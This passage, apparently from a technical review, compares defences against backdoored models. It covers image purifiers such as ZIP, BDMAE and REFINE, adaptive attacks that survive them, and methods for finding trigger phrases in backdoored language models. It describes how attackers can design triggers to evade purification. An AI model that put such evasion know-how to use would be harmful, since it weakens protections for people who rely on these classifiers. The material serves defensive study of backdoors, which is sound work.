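The corollary also allows a much worse outcome, in which the trigger returns at full strength. In the four-pixel example, x₀ is 100 everywhere and A†Ap is 30 everywhere. If δ′ is (−30, −30, −30, +90), which averages zero, the output is (100, 100, 100, 220). The theorem doesn't limit the size of δ′ because its bound applies only after blurring. ZIP's protection therefore depends on the diffusion model not regenerating the trigger, which only experiments can test.

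### Loosening the guide

Since the omitted term matters most near the end, Shi and colleagues reduce the influence of the blurred picture as the process goes on. They replace x̂ₜ with

x̃ₜ = (1 − sₜ^λ) · x̂ₜ + sₜ^λ · xₜ

where λ is a setting of zero or more. At λ = 0 the diffusion model runs without any guide, and a very large λ keeps the guide at full strength throughout. The table shows the weight of the guided picture for the two values they used.

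| sₜ | λ = 2 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

In the last steps the diffusion model is mostly unconstrained, so it can move the image away from both the trigger's trace and the true content. The corollary doesn't apply to this version because the block averages no longer have to match the input's.

A comparison on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, suggests how much loosening the constraint matters. DDNM, a method for repairing damaged pictures, applies the same kind of constraint throughout restoration. When Shi and colleagues blurred pictures with a blended trigger and restored them with DDNM, the ASR was still 93.37%, compared with 8.35% with ZIP. DDNM kept more clean accuracy (85.37%, compared with 81.42% for ZIP), so it was reproducing the input faithfully, including the trigger.

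DiffPure, a method designed against adversarial examples, adds noise to a picture and then removes it without a guide. Against a patch trigger, DiffPure alone left the ASR at 91.41%. Blurring the picture first lowered the ASR to 10.16%, but clean accuracy fell to 75.13%, compared with 84.05% for ZIP, because DiffPure could not recover the detail the blur removed.

### Results against three attacks

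Shi and colleagues trained ResNet-34 classifiers on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Imagenette, and poisoned 5% of the training data in each case. They used three attacks:

- a patch of random colours, 2 by 2 pixels on the small pictures and 9 by 9 on Imagenette's pictures of 256 by 256
- a patch of the same size that varies in place and appearance when the attacker uses it (PhysicalBA)
- random noise blended over the whole picture at a strength of 0.2

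The diffusion model was a public one from OpenAI. The table gives averages over the three attacks.

| Dataset | ASR before | ASR after | PA before | PA after | CA before | CA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.56% | 5.87% | 10.41% | 72.47% | 82.62% | 77.23% |
| Traffic signs | 99.96% | 7.10% | 5.73% | 90.74% | 96.65% | 95.79% |
| Imagenette | 89.11% | 8.94% | 19.82% | 82.96% | 87.27% | 84.24% |

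The PA of about 10% on CIFAR-10 before cleaning apparently comes from triggered pictures that really belong to the target class, which make up a tenth of the test set. Ordinary mistakes may account for part of the ASR that remains after cleaning. The CIFAR-10 models then misclassify 23% of clean pictures, and if those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 2.5% of pictures would get the target label by accident.

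Blending was the hardest case on CIFAR-10. ZIP lowered its ASR to 7.75%, so the model rarely gave the attacker's chosen answer, but it classified only 57.98% of the triggered pictures correctly and got about two in five wrong.

Shi and colleagues also tested blurring without the diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average ASR to 8.64%, nearly as low as with ZIP, but clean accuracy fell to 51.98%. So for small images, blurring is mostly what disables the trigger, and the diffusion model mainly repairs the damage blurring does to the image. On traffic signs, the repair added little because clean accuracy was still 93.55% after blurring alone. On Imagenette, blurring alone left an average ASR of 42.75%, so the diffusion model also helped disable the trigger.

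### How strong to make the blur

A stronger blur destroys more of both the trigger and the picture. Shi and colleagues measured this on Imagenette with blocks of different widths. The last column is the clean accuracy of the model with the blended trigger.

| Transformation | ASR, patch | ASR, varying patch | ASR, blended | CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, blocks of 2 | 7.55% | 22.88% | 26.11% | 84.05% |
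| Blur, blocks of 4 | 7.15% | 10.91% | 8.35% | 81.42% |
| Blur, blocks of 8 | 13.41% | 19.43% | 7.69% | 71.03% |
| Grayscale | 10.79% | 17.51% | 99.40% | 79.79% |

Increasing the block size from 2 to 4 cuts the ASR of the blended trigger by two thirds and lowers clean accuracy by less than 3 points. Increasing it to 8 lowers clean accuracy by another 10 points, with almost no further reduction in ASR.

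The strongest blur even raises the ASR for the two patch triggers, possibly because the rebuilt images are too unclear to classify reliably and backdoored models tend to assign such images the target label. The label maps by Su and colleagues show the same tendency.

Grayscale fails completely against the blended noise. It removes the noise's colour but keeps each pixel's brightness, so the pattern's fine detail still reaches the diffusion model.

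Shi and colleagues chose the blur to suit the attack. Their main figures for Imagenette use blocks of 2 for the fixed patch and blocks of 4 for the other two triggers. They also set λ to 2 for the blended trigger and to 10 for the patches. A "zero-shot" defender is supposed to know nothing about the attack, and so couldn't make these choices.

The choice of blocks made little difference. Using blocks of 4 for all three attacks would have changed the average ASR on Imagenette from 8.94% to 8.80% and clean accuracy from 84.24% to 83.82%. Shi and colleagues don't report the effect of using one λ for every attack.

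### An attacker who expects the blur

A trigger that survives purification would defeat ZIP, and an attacker can train a model to respond to one. Shi and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knows the defence and can only poison data. The attacker adds the trigger to 5% of the training pictures, runs those pictures through ZIP with blur and grayscale, and gives them the target label. The model learns to respond to whatever ZIP leaves of the trigger. Later, the attacker submits pictures with the original trigger and relies on the defender's use of ZIP to convert it into the form the model learned.

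| Defence | ASR, patch | CA, patch | ASR, blended | CA, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.00% | 82.36% | 21.83% | 85.42% |
| ZIP, blur and grayscale | 79.89% | 58.01% | 75.21% | 75.79% |
| ZIP, grayscale only | 73.52% | 63.26% | 40.71% | 73.80% |
| ZIP, blur only | 18.47% | 82.39% | 28.83% | 81.63% |

When the defender uses the transformations the attacker expected, the attack succeeds more than three times as often as with no defence. Shi and colleagues recommend varying the transformation, and point out that an attacker may not know which one the defender uses. Switching to blur alone lowers the ASR to 18.47% and 28.83%. These are roughly the rates without ZIP, though the rate for the blended trigger is 7 points higher. The switch stops ZIP from helping the attacker, but does little to reduce the original trigger's own success.

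The 24-point fall in clean accuracy, to 58.01%, suggests another problem, because ZIP normally lowers it by a few points. In this attack, the poisoned samples were the only training pictures that had gone through ZIP, so the model may have learned to treat the marks of purification as a trigger. If so, purifying a clean picture could itself activate the backdoor.

Shi and colleagues tested one guess by the attacker and two alternatives for the defender. They didn't test an attacker who prepares poisoned samples with several transformations, including blur alone. Nor did they test adding cleaned pictures with correct labels, which an attacker could do so that the model would respond only to the trigger's remains and clean accuracy wouldn't reveal the attack.

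### The time per picture

A diffusion model normally takes about a thousand steps to make a picture, and each step runs a large network. Shi and colleagues used a known shortcut that skips most of the steps, so ZIP needs only 20.

Tiling saves more time. The diffusion model works on pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, so 64 CIFAR-10 pictures fit into one, and ZIP can clean them together. This made purification 33 times as fast per picture, but it works only if many pictures arrive at once.

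For pictures that arrive one at a time, they suggest cleaning only those that SCALE-UP flags, and report a 39-fold speedup when 5% of the pictures are poisoned. This is surprisingly high, because a detector that caught every poisoned picture would send at least one picture in 20 to ZIP, limiting the speedup to 20-fold. Either about half of the poisoned pictures escaped cleaning or the figure includes some other saving. False alarms would reduce the speedup further. If SCALE-UP also flagged a fifth of clean pictures, about the lowest rate Hou and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, ZIP would clean nearly a quarter of all pictures, and the speedup would be about fourfold.

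Shi and colleagues say that the faster versions of ZIP can take less time than the classification itself, but they timed the classifier on one picture at a time. Later measurements are less favourable. Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, measured 1.04 seconds for each Imagenette picture on a data-centre graphics processor. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BDFirewall*, measured 7.49 seconds for a single picture and 39.68 seconds for a batch of 64, or about 0.6 seconds per picture. They describe ZIP as using 1,000 steps, so they may not have timed the 20-step version. A second or more per picture would be acceptable for checking uploaded photographs but not for reading traffic signs from a moving car.

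### Results on other triggers

Shi and colleagues tested only small patches and random noise, which blurring easily weakens. Later papers used ZIP as a baseline against a wider range of triggers and report very different results. The table gives the ASR that remained after cleaning on CIFAR-10. The last column comes from *Lite-BD* (2026), which proposes a lighter purification method.

| Trigger | Shi and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Li and colleagues | *Lite-BD* |
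|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 5.5% | 0.9% | 81.1% | 100% |
| Blended | 7.8% | 1.6% | 29.3% | 6.4% |
| Warp | – | 9.1% | 32.2% | 5.4% |
| Waves across the picture (SIG) | – | – | 92.7% | 92.0% |
| Smooth pattern (LF) | – | – | 77.9% | – |
| Input-aware | – | – | 14.1% | – |
| Faint pattern made for each picture (ISSBA) | – | – | 1.4% | – |
| Fewer shades of colour (BPP) | – | – | 3.4% | – |

The largest disagreement is over the simplest trigger. Yu and colleagues copied the attack settings of Shi and colleagues, including the 2-by-2-pixel patch. Li and colleagues used a 3-by-3 grid and poisoned 10% of the data instead of 5%. The size difference may matter a good deal. If the blur uses blocks of 2, a 2-by-2 patch in the corner fills exactly one block and becomes a single flat colour. A 3-by-3 patch spreads over four blocks, so a coarse version of the trigger survives for the diffusion model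 to build on.

This explanation is only a guess, and the teams' runs differed in other ways. In the patch tests, ZIP lowered clean accuracy by 3 points for Shi and colleagues but by 17 points for Li and colleagues, even though the latter used the official code. Each of the three later papers also proposes a rival method. Still, two of the papers found that a patch trigger worked most of the time even after ZIP was applied, so the original result for patches holds, at best, only for very small patches.

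The other rows mostly fit what a blur can and can't remove. ZIP does well against ISSBA and BPP, which alter fine detail. It fails against the waves and the smooth pattern, which change little from one pixel to the next, so they keep most of their strength in the block averages. On Imagenette, Li and colleagues found an ASR of 91.3% for the waves and 97.6% for the smooth pattern. The diffusion model doesn't remove these triggers either, perhaps because gradual changes in brightness look like ordinary shading.

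Across the eleven attacks that Li and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate after cleaning was 47%. They attribute this to ZIP applying the same transformation to the whole image, whatever the trigger. In their pictures of the intermediate steps, the blur often left the trigger visible while damaging the content around it.

ZIP can also reduce clean accuracy far more than it did in the original tests. Yu and colleagues found that, on a CIFAR-10 model with a warping trigger, ZIP left the attack with an ASR of only 9.12% but lowered clean accuracy from 88.47% to 58.77%. On Imagenette, whose pictures are larger, ZIP reduced the ASR of the same kind of attack to 2.26%, and average clean accuracy over their five attacks fell from 86.15% to 81.25%.

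### Other kinds of model

ZIP changes only the input image, so a defender can use it with any model that takes images. Yu and colleagues tested it on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, against an attack that uses a nearly invisible pattern. The attack success rate fell from 98.3% to 1.1% on a dataset of everyday objects and from 99.3% to 5.7% on a dataset of pet breeds. Clean accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points on the objects and 5.8 on the pets.

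ZIP did less well on a model that enlarges and sharpens pictures, where the backdoor makes the model output a picture of the attacker's choice. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, Yu and colleagues found that ZIP lowered the output's similarity to the attacker's picture from 0.86 to 0.38, but for clean inputs it also lowered the similarity to the correct output from 0.89 to 0.69. Detail invented by a diffusion model does more harm here than in a classifier, because this model's purpose is to bring out fine detail.

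*BackdoorIDS* (2026) compares cleaning with rejection on pre-trained image encoders, networks that turn pictures into features for other models to use. Its detector discards the pictures it flags, which lowered the ASR of two attacks to 4.53% and 3.00%, well below ZIP's results. It also discarded some clean pictures, so it reduced clean accuracy more than ZIP did.

This kind of cleaning seems to work less well on models that answer questions about pictures. *BadToken* (2025) reports that ZIP only partly protected a backdoored version of LLaVA, an open model of this type. Patch triggers in particular often remained recognisable after purification and still activated the backdoor.

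Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, offer a possible reason. They applied increasingly strong simple transformations, rather than ZIP, to triggered pictures. The ASR fell for a CLIP model trained from scratch on poisoned data but barely changed for LLaVA, which had acquired its backdoor during fine-tuning. In LLaVA, the parts of the picture with the trigger drew the model's attention away from the user's text. When Zhang and colleagues forced the model to spread its attention evenly over the picture, the backdoor stopped working, even though the whole trigger was still there. This remedy requires access to the model's internals, so someone who can only send it pictures can't use it.

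Shi and colleagues warn that ZIP may do worse on highly specialised images unlike those its diffusion model was trained on. They suggest choosing a better-matched diffusion model or fine-tuning the existing one on a sample of such images. Fine-tuning would require the defender to collect images, which ZIP was designed to avoid.

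## Other ways of cleaning an input

ZIP blurs the whole picture in the same way, whatever the trigger looks like. Most other purifiers make narrower assumptions about the trigger. This can preserve more of the picture, but an attacker can try to design a trigger that violates those assumptions.

### Moving the trigger

ShrinkPad makes the picture slightly smaller and adds a black border to restore its size. Suppose a 32-by-32-pixel picture has a 2-by-2 patch in the bottom right corner. Shrinking the picture to 28 by 28 and adding a 2-pixel border moves the patch in from the corner and reduces its width to 1.75 pixels, so its colours mix with those of neighbouring pixels. A model that learned to recognise that exact patch in that corner may no longer respond to it. Like ZIP, ShrinkPad needs only one query per picture, and Yu and colleagues measured a delay of 0.005 seconds.

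In tests by Shi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, ShrinkPad lowered the ASR of a fixed patch from 99.98% to 9.34%, and of blended noise from 99.96% to 2.28%. Clean accuracy also fell by about 20 points, probably because the classifiers had not been trained on shrunken pictures with black borders.

PhysicalBA defeats ShrinkPad by training the model on transformed versions of the triggered pictures, so it learns to recognise the trigger in many sizes and positions. With ShrinkPad in place, Shi and colleagues still measured an ASR of 90.50% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on traffic signs. On Imagenette the ASR rose from 72.94% to 96.81%. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by less than 3 points, which suggests that the varied training also taught the model to classify shrunken clean pictures.

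The evasion doesn't always work. Yu and colleagues also found an ASR of 91% on CIFAR-10 but only 3% on traffic signs, and *REFINE* reports 14% on CIFAR-10. The outcome presumably depends on how closely the attacker's variations match the defender's shrinking.

A stronger setting doesn't reliably help either. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested a weak and a strong version of ShrinkPad on CIFAR-10 in *Mask and Restore*. When the trigger was a checkerboard in all four corners, the ASR was 98.6% with the weak version and 6.1% with the strong one. But averaged over a range of ordinary patches, the ASR was higher with the strong version (57.9%) than with the weak one (45.0%).

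### Finding the trigger and painting over it

Februus and BDMAE look for the region that contains the trigger, remove that region and fill the gap with an image generator, leaving the rest of the image unchanged.

Februus finds the region with GradCAM, which uses the classifier's gradients to map the parts of the picture that contributed most to the label, so the defender needs white-box access. The defender also needs a generator trained on suitable pictures. Sun and colleagues couldn't test Februus on ImageNet because nobody had released one for that dataset.

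BDMAE, their own method, needs only labels. Its generator is a public masked autoencoder, a network trained to restore hidden parts of pictures. BDMAE works in four steps:

1. Divide the picture into 14 by 14 squares, hide a random 75% of them and let the autoencoder restore them. Repeat with many random masks.
2. Give each square two scores. One measures how much the restored square differs from the original, and the other how often the label changed when the square was hidden.
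3. Refine the scores over ten rounds. In each round, hide half of the most suspicious squares, favouring ones that touch. If the label changes, raise the scores of the hidden squares and lower those of the other suspicious squares. If it doesn't, do the opposite.
4. Average the two scores and repaint the highest-scoring squares, up to a quarter of the picture.

The third step matters because the first scores barely separate the trigger from the background. Suppose the trigger fits in one square, and the label changes whenever a mask hides the trigger. Out of 100 masks, about 75 hide the trigger, so its square gets a label score of 0.75. Any other square, though unrelated to the backdoor, is also hidden in about 56 of those 75 masks, so it scores 0.56.

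Shi and colleagues compared BDMAE with ZIP on CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, BDMAE | ASR, ZIP | CA, no defence | CA, BDMAE | CA, ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.98% | 1.12% | 5.53% | 82.31% | 81.44% | 78.97% |
| Blended noise | 99.96% | 99.88% | 7.75% | 80.26% | 78.57% | 72.62% |

BDMAE does better against the patch on both measures because it can remove the whole trigger and leave nearly everything else alone. The blended noise covers the whole picture, so there is no location to find. Hiding 147 of the 196 squares leaves 49 that still contain the noise, and if those are enough to produce the target label, the label never changes and every square gets a label score of zero. Even a perfect map of the trigger wouldn't help much, since BDMAE repaints at most a quarter of the picture. ZIP weakens the noise everywhere, but it lowers clean accuracy more.

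Later results are mostly consistent with this. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 after applying BDMAE, with figures from Yu and colleagues, *REFINE*, and *SampDetox* (Yang, Jia and colleagues).

| Trigger | Yu and colleagues | *REFINE* | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.7% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Blended | 30.5% | 84.8% | 96.5% |
| Warp | 57.3% | 99.9% | 50.6% |

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that BDMAE is meant for local triggers, and suggest transforming the picture first if the trigger might cover all of it. They report an ASR of only 14% to 17% for an attack they call "Blended", but its trigger is also local, a faint patch of noise in one corner.

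Clean pictures cause a different problem. They contain no trigger, so the region that decides the label is the object itself. On a face dataset, Februus lowered clean accuracy from 95.5% to about 65%, yet the model classified 89% of the triggered faces correctly. On 100 classes of ImageNet, BDMAE with the larger autoencoder lowered clean accuracy from 82.3% to 69.5%, while the model classified 73.9% of triggered pictures correctly. In both cases the model classified triggered pictures correctly more often than clean ones, probably because the defence painted over the trigger and spared the object.

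### Light noise everywhere, strong noise in places

SampDetox, presented at NeurIPS 2024, combines treatment of the whole picture with a search for visible triggers. Yang and colleagues applied ten attacks to CIFAR-10 pictures and measured how visible each trigger was and how much random noise it could withstand. Only triggers that were easy to see withstood more than a little noise.

The method therefore works in two stages. It first adds 20 steps of noise to the whole picture and removes it with a diffusion model, which should destroy faint triggers. It then compares the result with the original, pixel by pixel. A conspicuous trigger should have changed more than its surroundings, because the diffusion model has never learned to draw it. SampDetox adds up to 120 steps of noise to each pixel, depending on how much that pixel changed, and runs the diffusion model again. (The printed algorithm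 multiplies 120 by the similarity of the two versions, which would put the most noise on unchanged pixels, so it presumably means the dissimilarity.)

The defender needs a diffusion model but no weights, scores or extra queries. On CIFAR-10, the stages divided the work much as intended:

| Trigger | ASR after light noise only | ASR after both stages | PA after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 1.9% | 2.0% | 86.7% |
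| Warp | 5.6% | 5.6% | 88.9% |
| Patch | 6.6% | 2.1% | 90.2% |
| Trojan Attack | 46.9% | 1.9% | 90.0% |
| Waves across the picture | 92.3% | 11.0% | 65.1% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points. Doubling the light noise to 40 steps would have lowered it by another 8 points and left the ASR of the faint triggers unchanged.

Yang and colleagues prove that adding noise always brings the distributions of triggered and clean pictures closer together. They don't prove that 20 steps bring them close enough, and on larger pictures they may not. Yu and colleagues found that SampDetox reduced the ASR of blended noise to 0.7% on CIFAR-10 but left it at 97.7% on Imagenette. An Imagenette picture has 64 times as many pixels, so the classifier may average out the added noise and still detect the pattern. That would make the trigger both faint and robust, a combination found in none of the ten attacks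 on CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, Yu and colleagues found that SampDetox lowered average clean accuracy from 98% to 52%.

### Changing what the labels mean

An ordinary purifier can change a picture only so much, because the same classifier must still recognise it. *REFINE*, published at ICLR 2025, loosens this limit by shuffling the meanings of the classifier's output labels. For example, the output "yield" might now mean "stop", "speed limit" mean "yield" and "stop" mean "speed limit". A neural network T then learns to alter pictures of stop signs until the classifier labels them "yield". T can't leave a picture almost unchanged, because the answer would then be wrong.

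The defender picks a shuffle M in which no label keeps its meaning, and trains T to minimise

ℓ(ȳ, M(f(T(x)))) + λ · c

where f is the classifier, ȳ is the label it gave the unaltered picture x, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. The term c is smaller when T makes altered pictures of the same class similar and those of different classes distinct. The classifier's weights stay fixed, but the training needs gradients that pass through them, so this version requires white-box access. (An appendix describes a black-box version.) The defender also needs unlabelled pictures from the same distribution as the training data.

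*REFINE* reports an ASR below 3% for seven attacks on both CIFAR-10 and 50 classes of ImageNet. One of the attacks, BATT, uses a rotation of the picture as its trigger. Shrinking, repainting or blurring a rotated picture leaves it rotated. On CIFAR-10, ShrinkPad and BDMAE left BATT's ASR at 100% and ZIP left it at 98.9%, while *REFINE* lowered it to 1.2%. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by no more than 3 points. The paper reports that clean accuracy improved on ImageNet, but in its results it rose for three attacks and fell for the other four, by as much as 4.5 points.

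The low ASR is weaker evidence than it looks, because the shuffle can hide a successful attack. Suppose the attacker's target is "speed limit" and the trigger on a stop sign survives T. The classifier outputs "speed limit", which the shuffle translates to "yield". The backdoor has caused a wrong answer, but the test doesn't count it as a successful attack because "yield" isn't the target. Poisoned accuracy would show whether such errors remain, but the main comparison reports only ASR and clean accuracy. Without the shuffle, the ASR stayed between 63% and 99.5% for six of the seven attacks. The shuffle may lower the ASR by forcing T to destroy the trigger, or partly by renaming the attacker's label.

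The same doubt applies to a test in which the attacker knew the method and trained the backdoored model alongside their own transformation and shuffle. The ASR stayed near 1% because the defender's shuffle differed from the attacker's.

### Purifiers from 2025 and 2026

SemPurify, proposed by Yu and colleagues, blurs the picture as ZIP does but gives the generator more information about the original. A public image-tagging model first extracts tags, such as "church", "tower" and "sky", and numerical features from the unblurred picture. A text-to-image diffusion model then rebuilds the picture from the blurred version, the tags and the features. In one example, a patch made the classifier label a church as a dog, but the tags still described a church.

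The defender doesn't need clean pictures or access to the classifier's internals, but has to trust the tagging model. The table gives averages over five attacks on Imagenette, where accuracy on clean pictures was 86.2% without a defense. DataElixir, another diffusion method, cleans only the pictures its own detector flags.

| Purifier | CA | ASR | PA | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 77.8% | 20.3% | 58.5% | 0.005 |
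| BDMAE | 80.7% | 35.7% | 44.8% | 0.21 |
| ZIP | 81.3% | 6.6% | 78.8% | 1.04 |
| DataElixir | 86.3% | 34.4% | 55.7% | 15.3 |
| SampDetox | 85.7% | 29.4% | 59.1% | 12.2 |
| SemPurify | 83.7% | 3.2% | 82.6% | 0.51 |

SemPurify has the lowest ASR and the highest poisoned accuracy, but it needs more than three times as much graphics memory as any of the others. Its features contribute more than its tags. On the model with a patch trigger, clean accuracy was 68.8% with tags alone and 83.2% with features, whether or not tags were added. Tags helped most against a faint cartoon blended over the picture, where they raised poisoned accuracy from 72.6% to 77.7%. For the warp, the paper gives SemPurify's poisoned accuracy as 82.3% in one table and 76.9% in another.

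The features come from the picture before blurring, so they could carry traces of a trigger past the blur. An attacker who knew the defence might design a trigger to exploit this, but the main experiments don't include such a trigger.

Other recent purifiers try not to treat all triggers the same way. BDFirewall, by Li and colleagues, works in stages matched to how visible a trigger is. According to Yu and colleagues, it needs some clean images to set its detection thresholds. *Lite-BD* returns to plain image transformations, applied in several stages, and criticises earlier purifiers for working only on local triggers.

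### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

The evidence so far comes from experiments with known attacks. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that for some tasks a defender can remove any backdoor, including those that no efficient algorithm can detect. They compare this to washing hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

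The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for a randomly scattered 15% of inputs, including 20 + 30. Instead of asking for 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, say 57, and asks for 20 + 57 = 77 and 30 − 57 = 73 (modulo 100), then for 77 + 73, which is 50. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so the result is right in most runs. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, though the user never learns whether the program was wrong about 20 + 30.

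An attacker would choose where to put the errors. They could corrupt every pair of numbers that adds up to 50, which is only 1% of all pairs but would always include the last question. A secure method therefore has to make each query, taken by itself, look like an ordinary random input, because the attacker can't corrupt many of those without making the model visibly inaccurate.

Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this when the true labels are numbers close to a linear function of the inputs, and the inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region. To find the label of an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a line through x*, each uniformly distributed over the region. The defender then queries the model at both points and extends the line through the two answers back to x*.

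For example, if the points lie 4 and 6 units from x* and the model outputs 11 and 15, the label rises by 2 per unit and must be 3 at x*. The defender never queries the model at x* itself, so the result is the same even if the attacker has made the model output 1,000 there. Repeating this with new points and taking the median removes the effect of occasional corrupted outputs.

This process amplifies small errors. If the model answers 11.1 and 14.9 instead, the estimate at x* is 3.5, so errors of 0.1 become an error of 0.5. With n input dimensions, the error can grow by a factor proportional to n. In a ball of 100 dimensions, half of all random points lie in the outermost 0.7% of the radius, so if x* is at the centre, the two points are usually far from it and at nearly the same distance. A second method also uses some correctly labelled examples and reduces the growth to about n^0.9, if the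 noise in the true labels isn't malicious.

The basic method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch would take a number of examples proportional to n. For every input, including one the attacker chose, the answer is guaranteed with overwhelming probability to lie within a set distance of a function that depends only on the true data, not on the suspicious model.

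Two further results extend the approach:

- Polynomials: If the true labels are close to a polynomial of degree d, the defender queries d + 1 points on the line and fits a curve through them. The error can grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d, so the model must be extremely accurate to begin with.
- Functions of yes-or-no inputs: With each input written as +1 or −1, any function is a weighted sum of products of inputs. If none of the nonzero weights is too small, the defender can use queries to find out which products matter, since an attacker can't hide them without ruining the model's accuracy. The defender then estimates the weights afresh from trusted examples, which gives a complete new model. This covers shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs.

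None of this contradicts the 2022 theorem on undetectable backdoors. A detector has to distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, even though the two may differ only on inputs it can't find. The cleaning procedure treats both models the same way and relies on a known structure in the true labels, which relates the label of one input to the labels of others. The defender can check the model's accuracy with a modest number of labelled examples but generally has to assume that the true labels have this structure.

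The proofs don't extend to the image purifiers. A purifier sends the classifier a picture that resembles the original, so an attacker could corrupt the model's answers for all pictures close to a chosen one without noticeably reducing its overall accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues raise this objection to randomised smoothing, a defence that averages predictions over noisy copies of an input. Their own method avoids the problem by querying points far from the original, but its proofs don't cover photographs, which aren't spread evenly over a convex region and have no known simple formula linking their pixels to their labels.

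## Finding backdoors in language models

A language model reads text and writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A backdoor's trigger is typically a word or phrase. The target may be a label, if someone uses the model as a classifier, but it can also be a sentence or a behavior such as writing insecure code.

### Why text is harder to search than pictures

A search for an image trigger can make a pixel slightly brighter and still have a valid image, but text can't be changed in such small steps. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a gradient step usually leads to a point that isn't any token's embedding. Suppose "cat", "dog" and "tree" have the embeddings (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and a gradient step moves from "cat" to (1, 1). The nearest token is still "cat", so rounding to a real token undoes the step.

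Trying every phrase isn't practical either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of three-token triggers is

100,000³ = 10¹⁵

or a million billion. Testing a thousand of them per second would take about 32,000 years, and each extra token would multiply that by 100,000.

The defender may also have no list of targets to check, because a chatbot's target can be any text. In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out that a seven-token target from a vocabulary of 32,000 has 32,000⁷ possibilities, or about 3 × 10³¹. They tried to find the trigger and target together by adjusting a phrase to make a backdoored model give the same reply to different prompts. With all four search methods, the loss swung up and down and ended at around 4.5 after 1,000 updates, whereas the true trigger and target gave a loss of 0.1.

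A search for a trigger can fail even when a reliable signal is available to guide it. In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) studied backdoors triggered by a pair of opening and closing markers, and scored candidate pairs with an attention measurement that drops sharply for the true pair. The true trigger ranked first among 192 candidates in every backdoored model. In one model it scored 0.395, while the next-lowest candidate scored 1.43.

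Russinovich then ran a greedy search, which changes the candidate step by step and keeps only changes that improve the score, but it never recovered the trigger. From random starts, it stalled at scores between 2.4 and 5,700 times the true trigger's. Starting from lookalikes of the trigger didn't help it find any tokens beyond those they already shared with the trigger. The score is largely flat except near the trigger, so most changes affect it too little to guide the search. This result comes from one family of backdoors, but it suggests that a text search needs either a more informative score or a better starting point.

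### CSO-LLM: discounting words that fit the target

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searches for triggers in language models used as classifiers, where every label is a single token. The defender needs the model's weights and a small set of labelled clean examples (50 in the tests), but no training data or clean model for comparison.

To test a label t, the search adds a candidate trigger z to clean texts from the other classes and calculates

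M(z) = average of [p(s | x, z) − p(t | x, z)]

where s is the true label of text x. M is close to 1 if the model still confidently gives the true labels, and close to −1 if z makes it confidently choose t.

This score is misleading because ordinary words can also favour a label. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) explains that adding "magnificent" to a negative review naturally pushes a model towards "positive", so a detector has to exclude such words. Li and colleagues trained a small model on film reviews and used the trigger "Tell me seriously" to make it classify negative reviews as positive. The trigger worked every time, but when they ranked about 30,000 tokens by M, "Effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th.

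A blacklist of positive words would probably have removed the trigger too, because the backdoored model assigned "positive" a probability of at least 0.98 when given the word "seriously" alone.

CSO-LLM instead adds a penalty, adapted from the one that Yang and colleagues designed for image classifiers. It compares two directions inside the model:

C(z) = average cosine between [φ(x, z) − φ(x)] and [φ(x′) − φ(x)]

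Here φ is the list of activations at a chosen layer, x is a text from another class, and x′ is a genuine example of class t. The left bracket is the shift the candidate causes, and the right bracket is the direction from x to x′. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Suppose a model represents a negative review as (0, 0) and a genuine positive one as (10, 0). If adding "excellent" moves the negative review to (4, 3), the cosine between that shift and the direction to the positive review is 0.8, because the word makes the review look more like a positive one. If adding "seriously" moves it to (0, 5), the cosine is 0. Either word may change the label, but only "excellent" does so by adding ordinary positive features.

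The search minimises

J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z)

With λ at 50, "seriously" rose from 830th to 2nd and "Effective" fell from 1st to 2,354th. (The printed scores don't fully match the printed ranks. For example, "MUST" has a better J than "infectious" but a worse rank.)

To choose the layer and λ, the defender makes copies of the suspect model, plants a known backdoor in some, and fine-tunes the others only on clean examples. The defender then picks the settings that most reliably separate the two groups.

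CSO-LLM builds the trigger one token at a time. It first scores every token in the vocabulary and keeps the best 20. It then tries adding every token to each of these in every position, and again keeps the best 20. It repeats this step until a longer trigger improves the score by less than 5%. With the 58,000 English tokens used for one model family, building a three-token trigger requires scoring about 5.9 million candidates per label, compared with 2 × 10¹⁴ for a full search. This search is also greedy, so it can succeed only if part of the trigger scores well by itself.

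A faster version applies gradient descent to the embeddings and never converts the result into words, so it can detect a backdoor but can't identify the trigger. On the smaller of two Qwen3 models, it took 20 minutes, compared with 1,400 for the word search.

### Recovering "mb" and "Tell me seriously"

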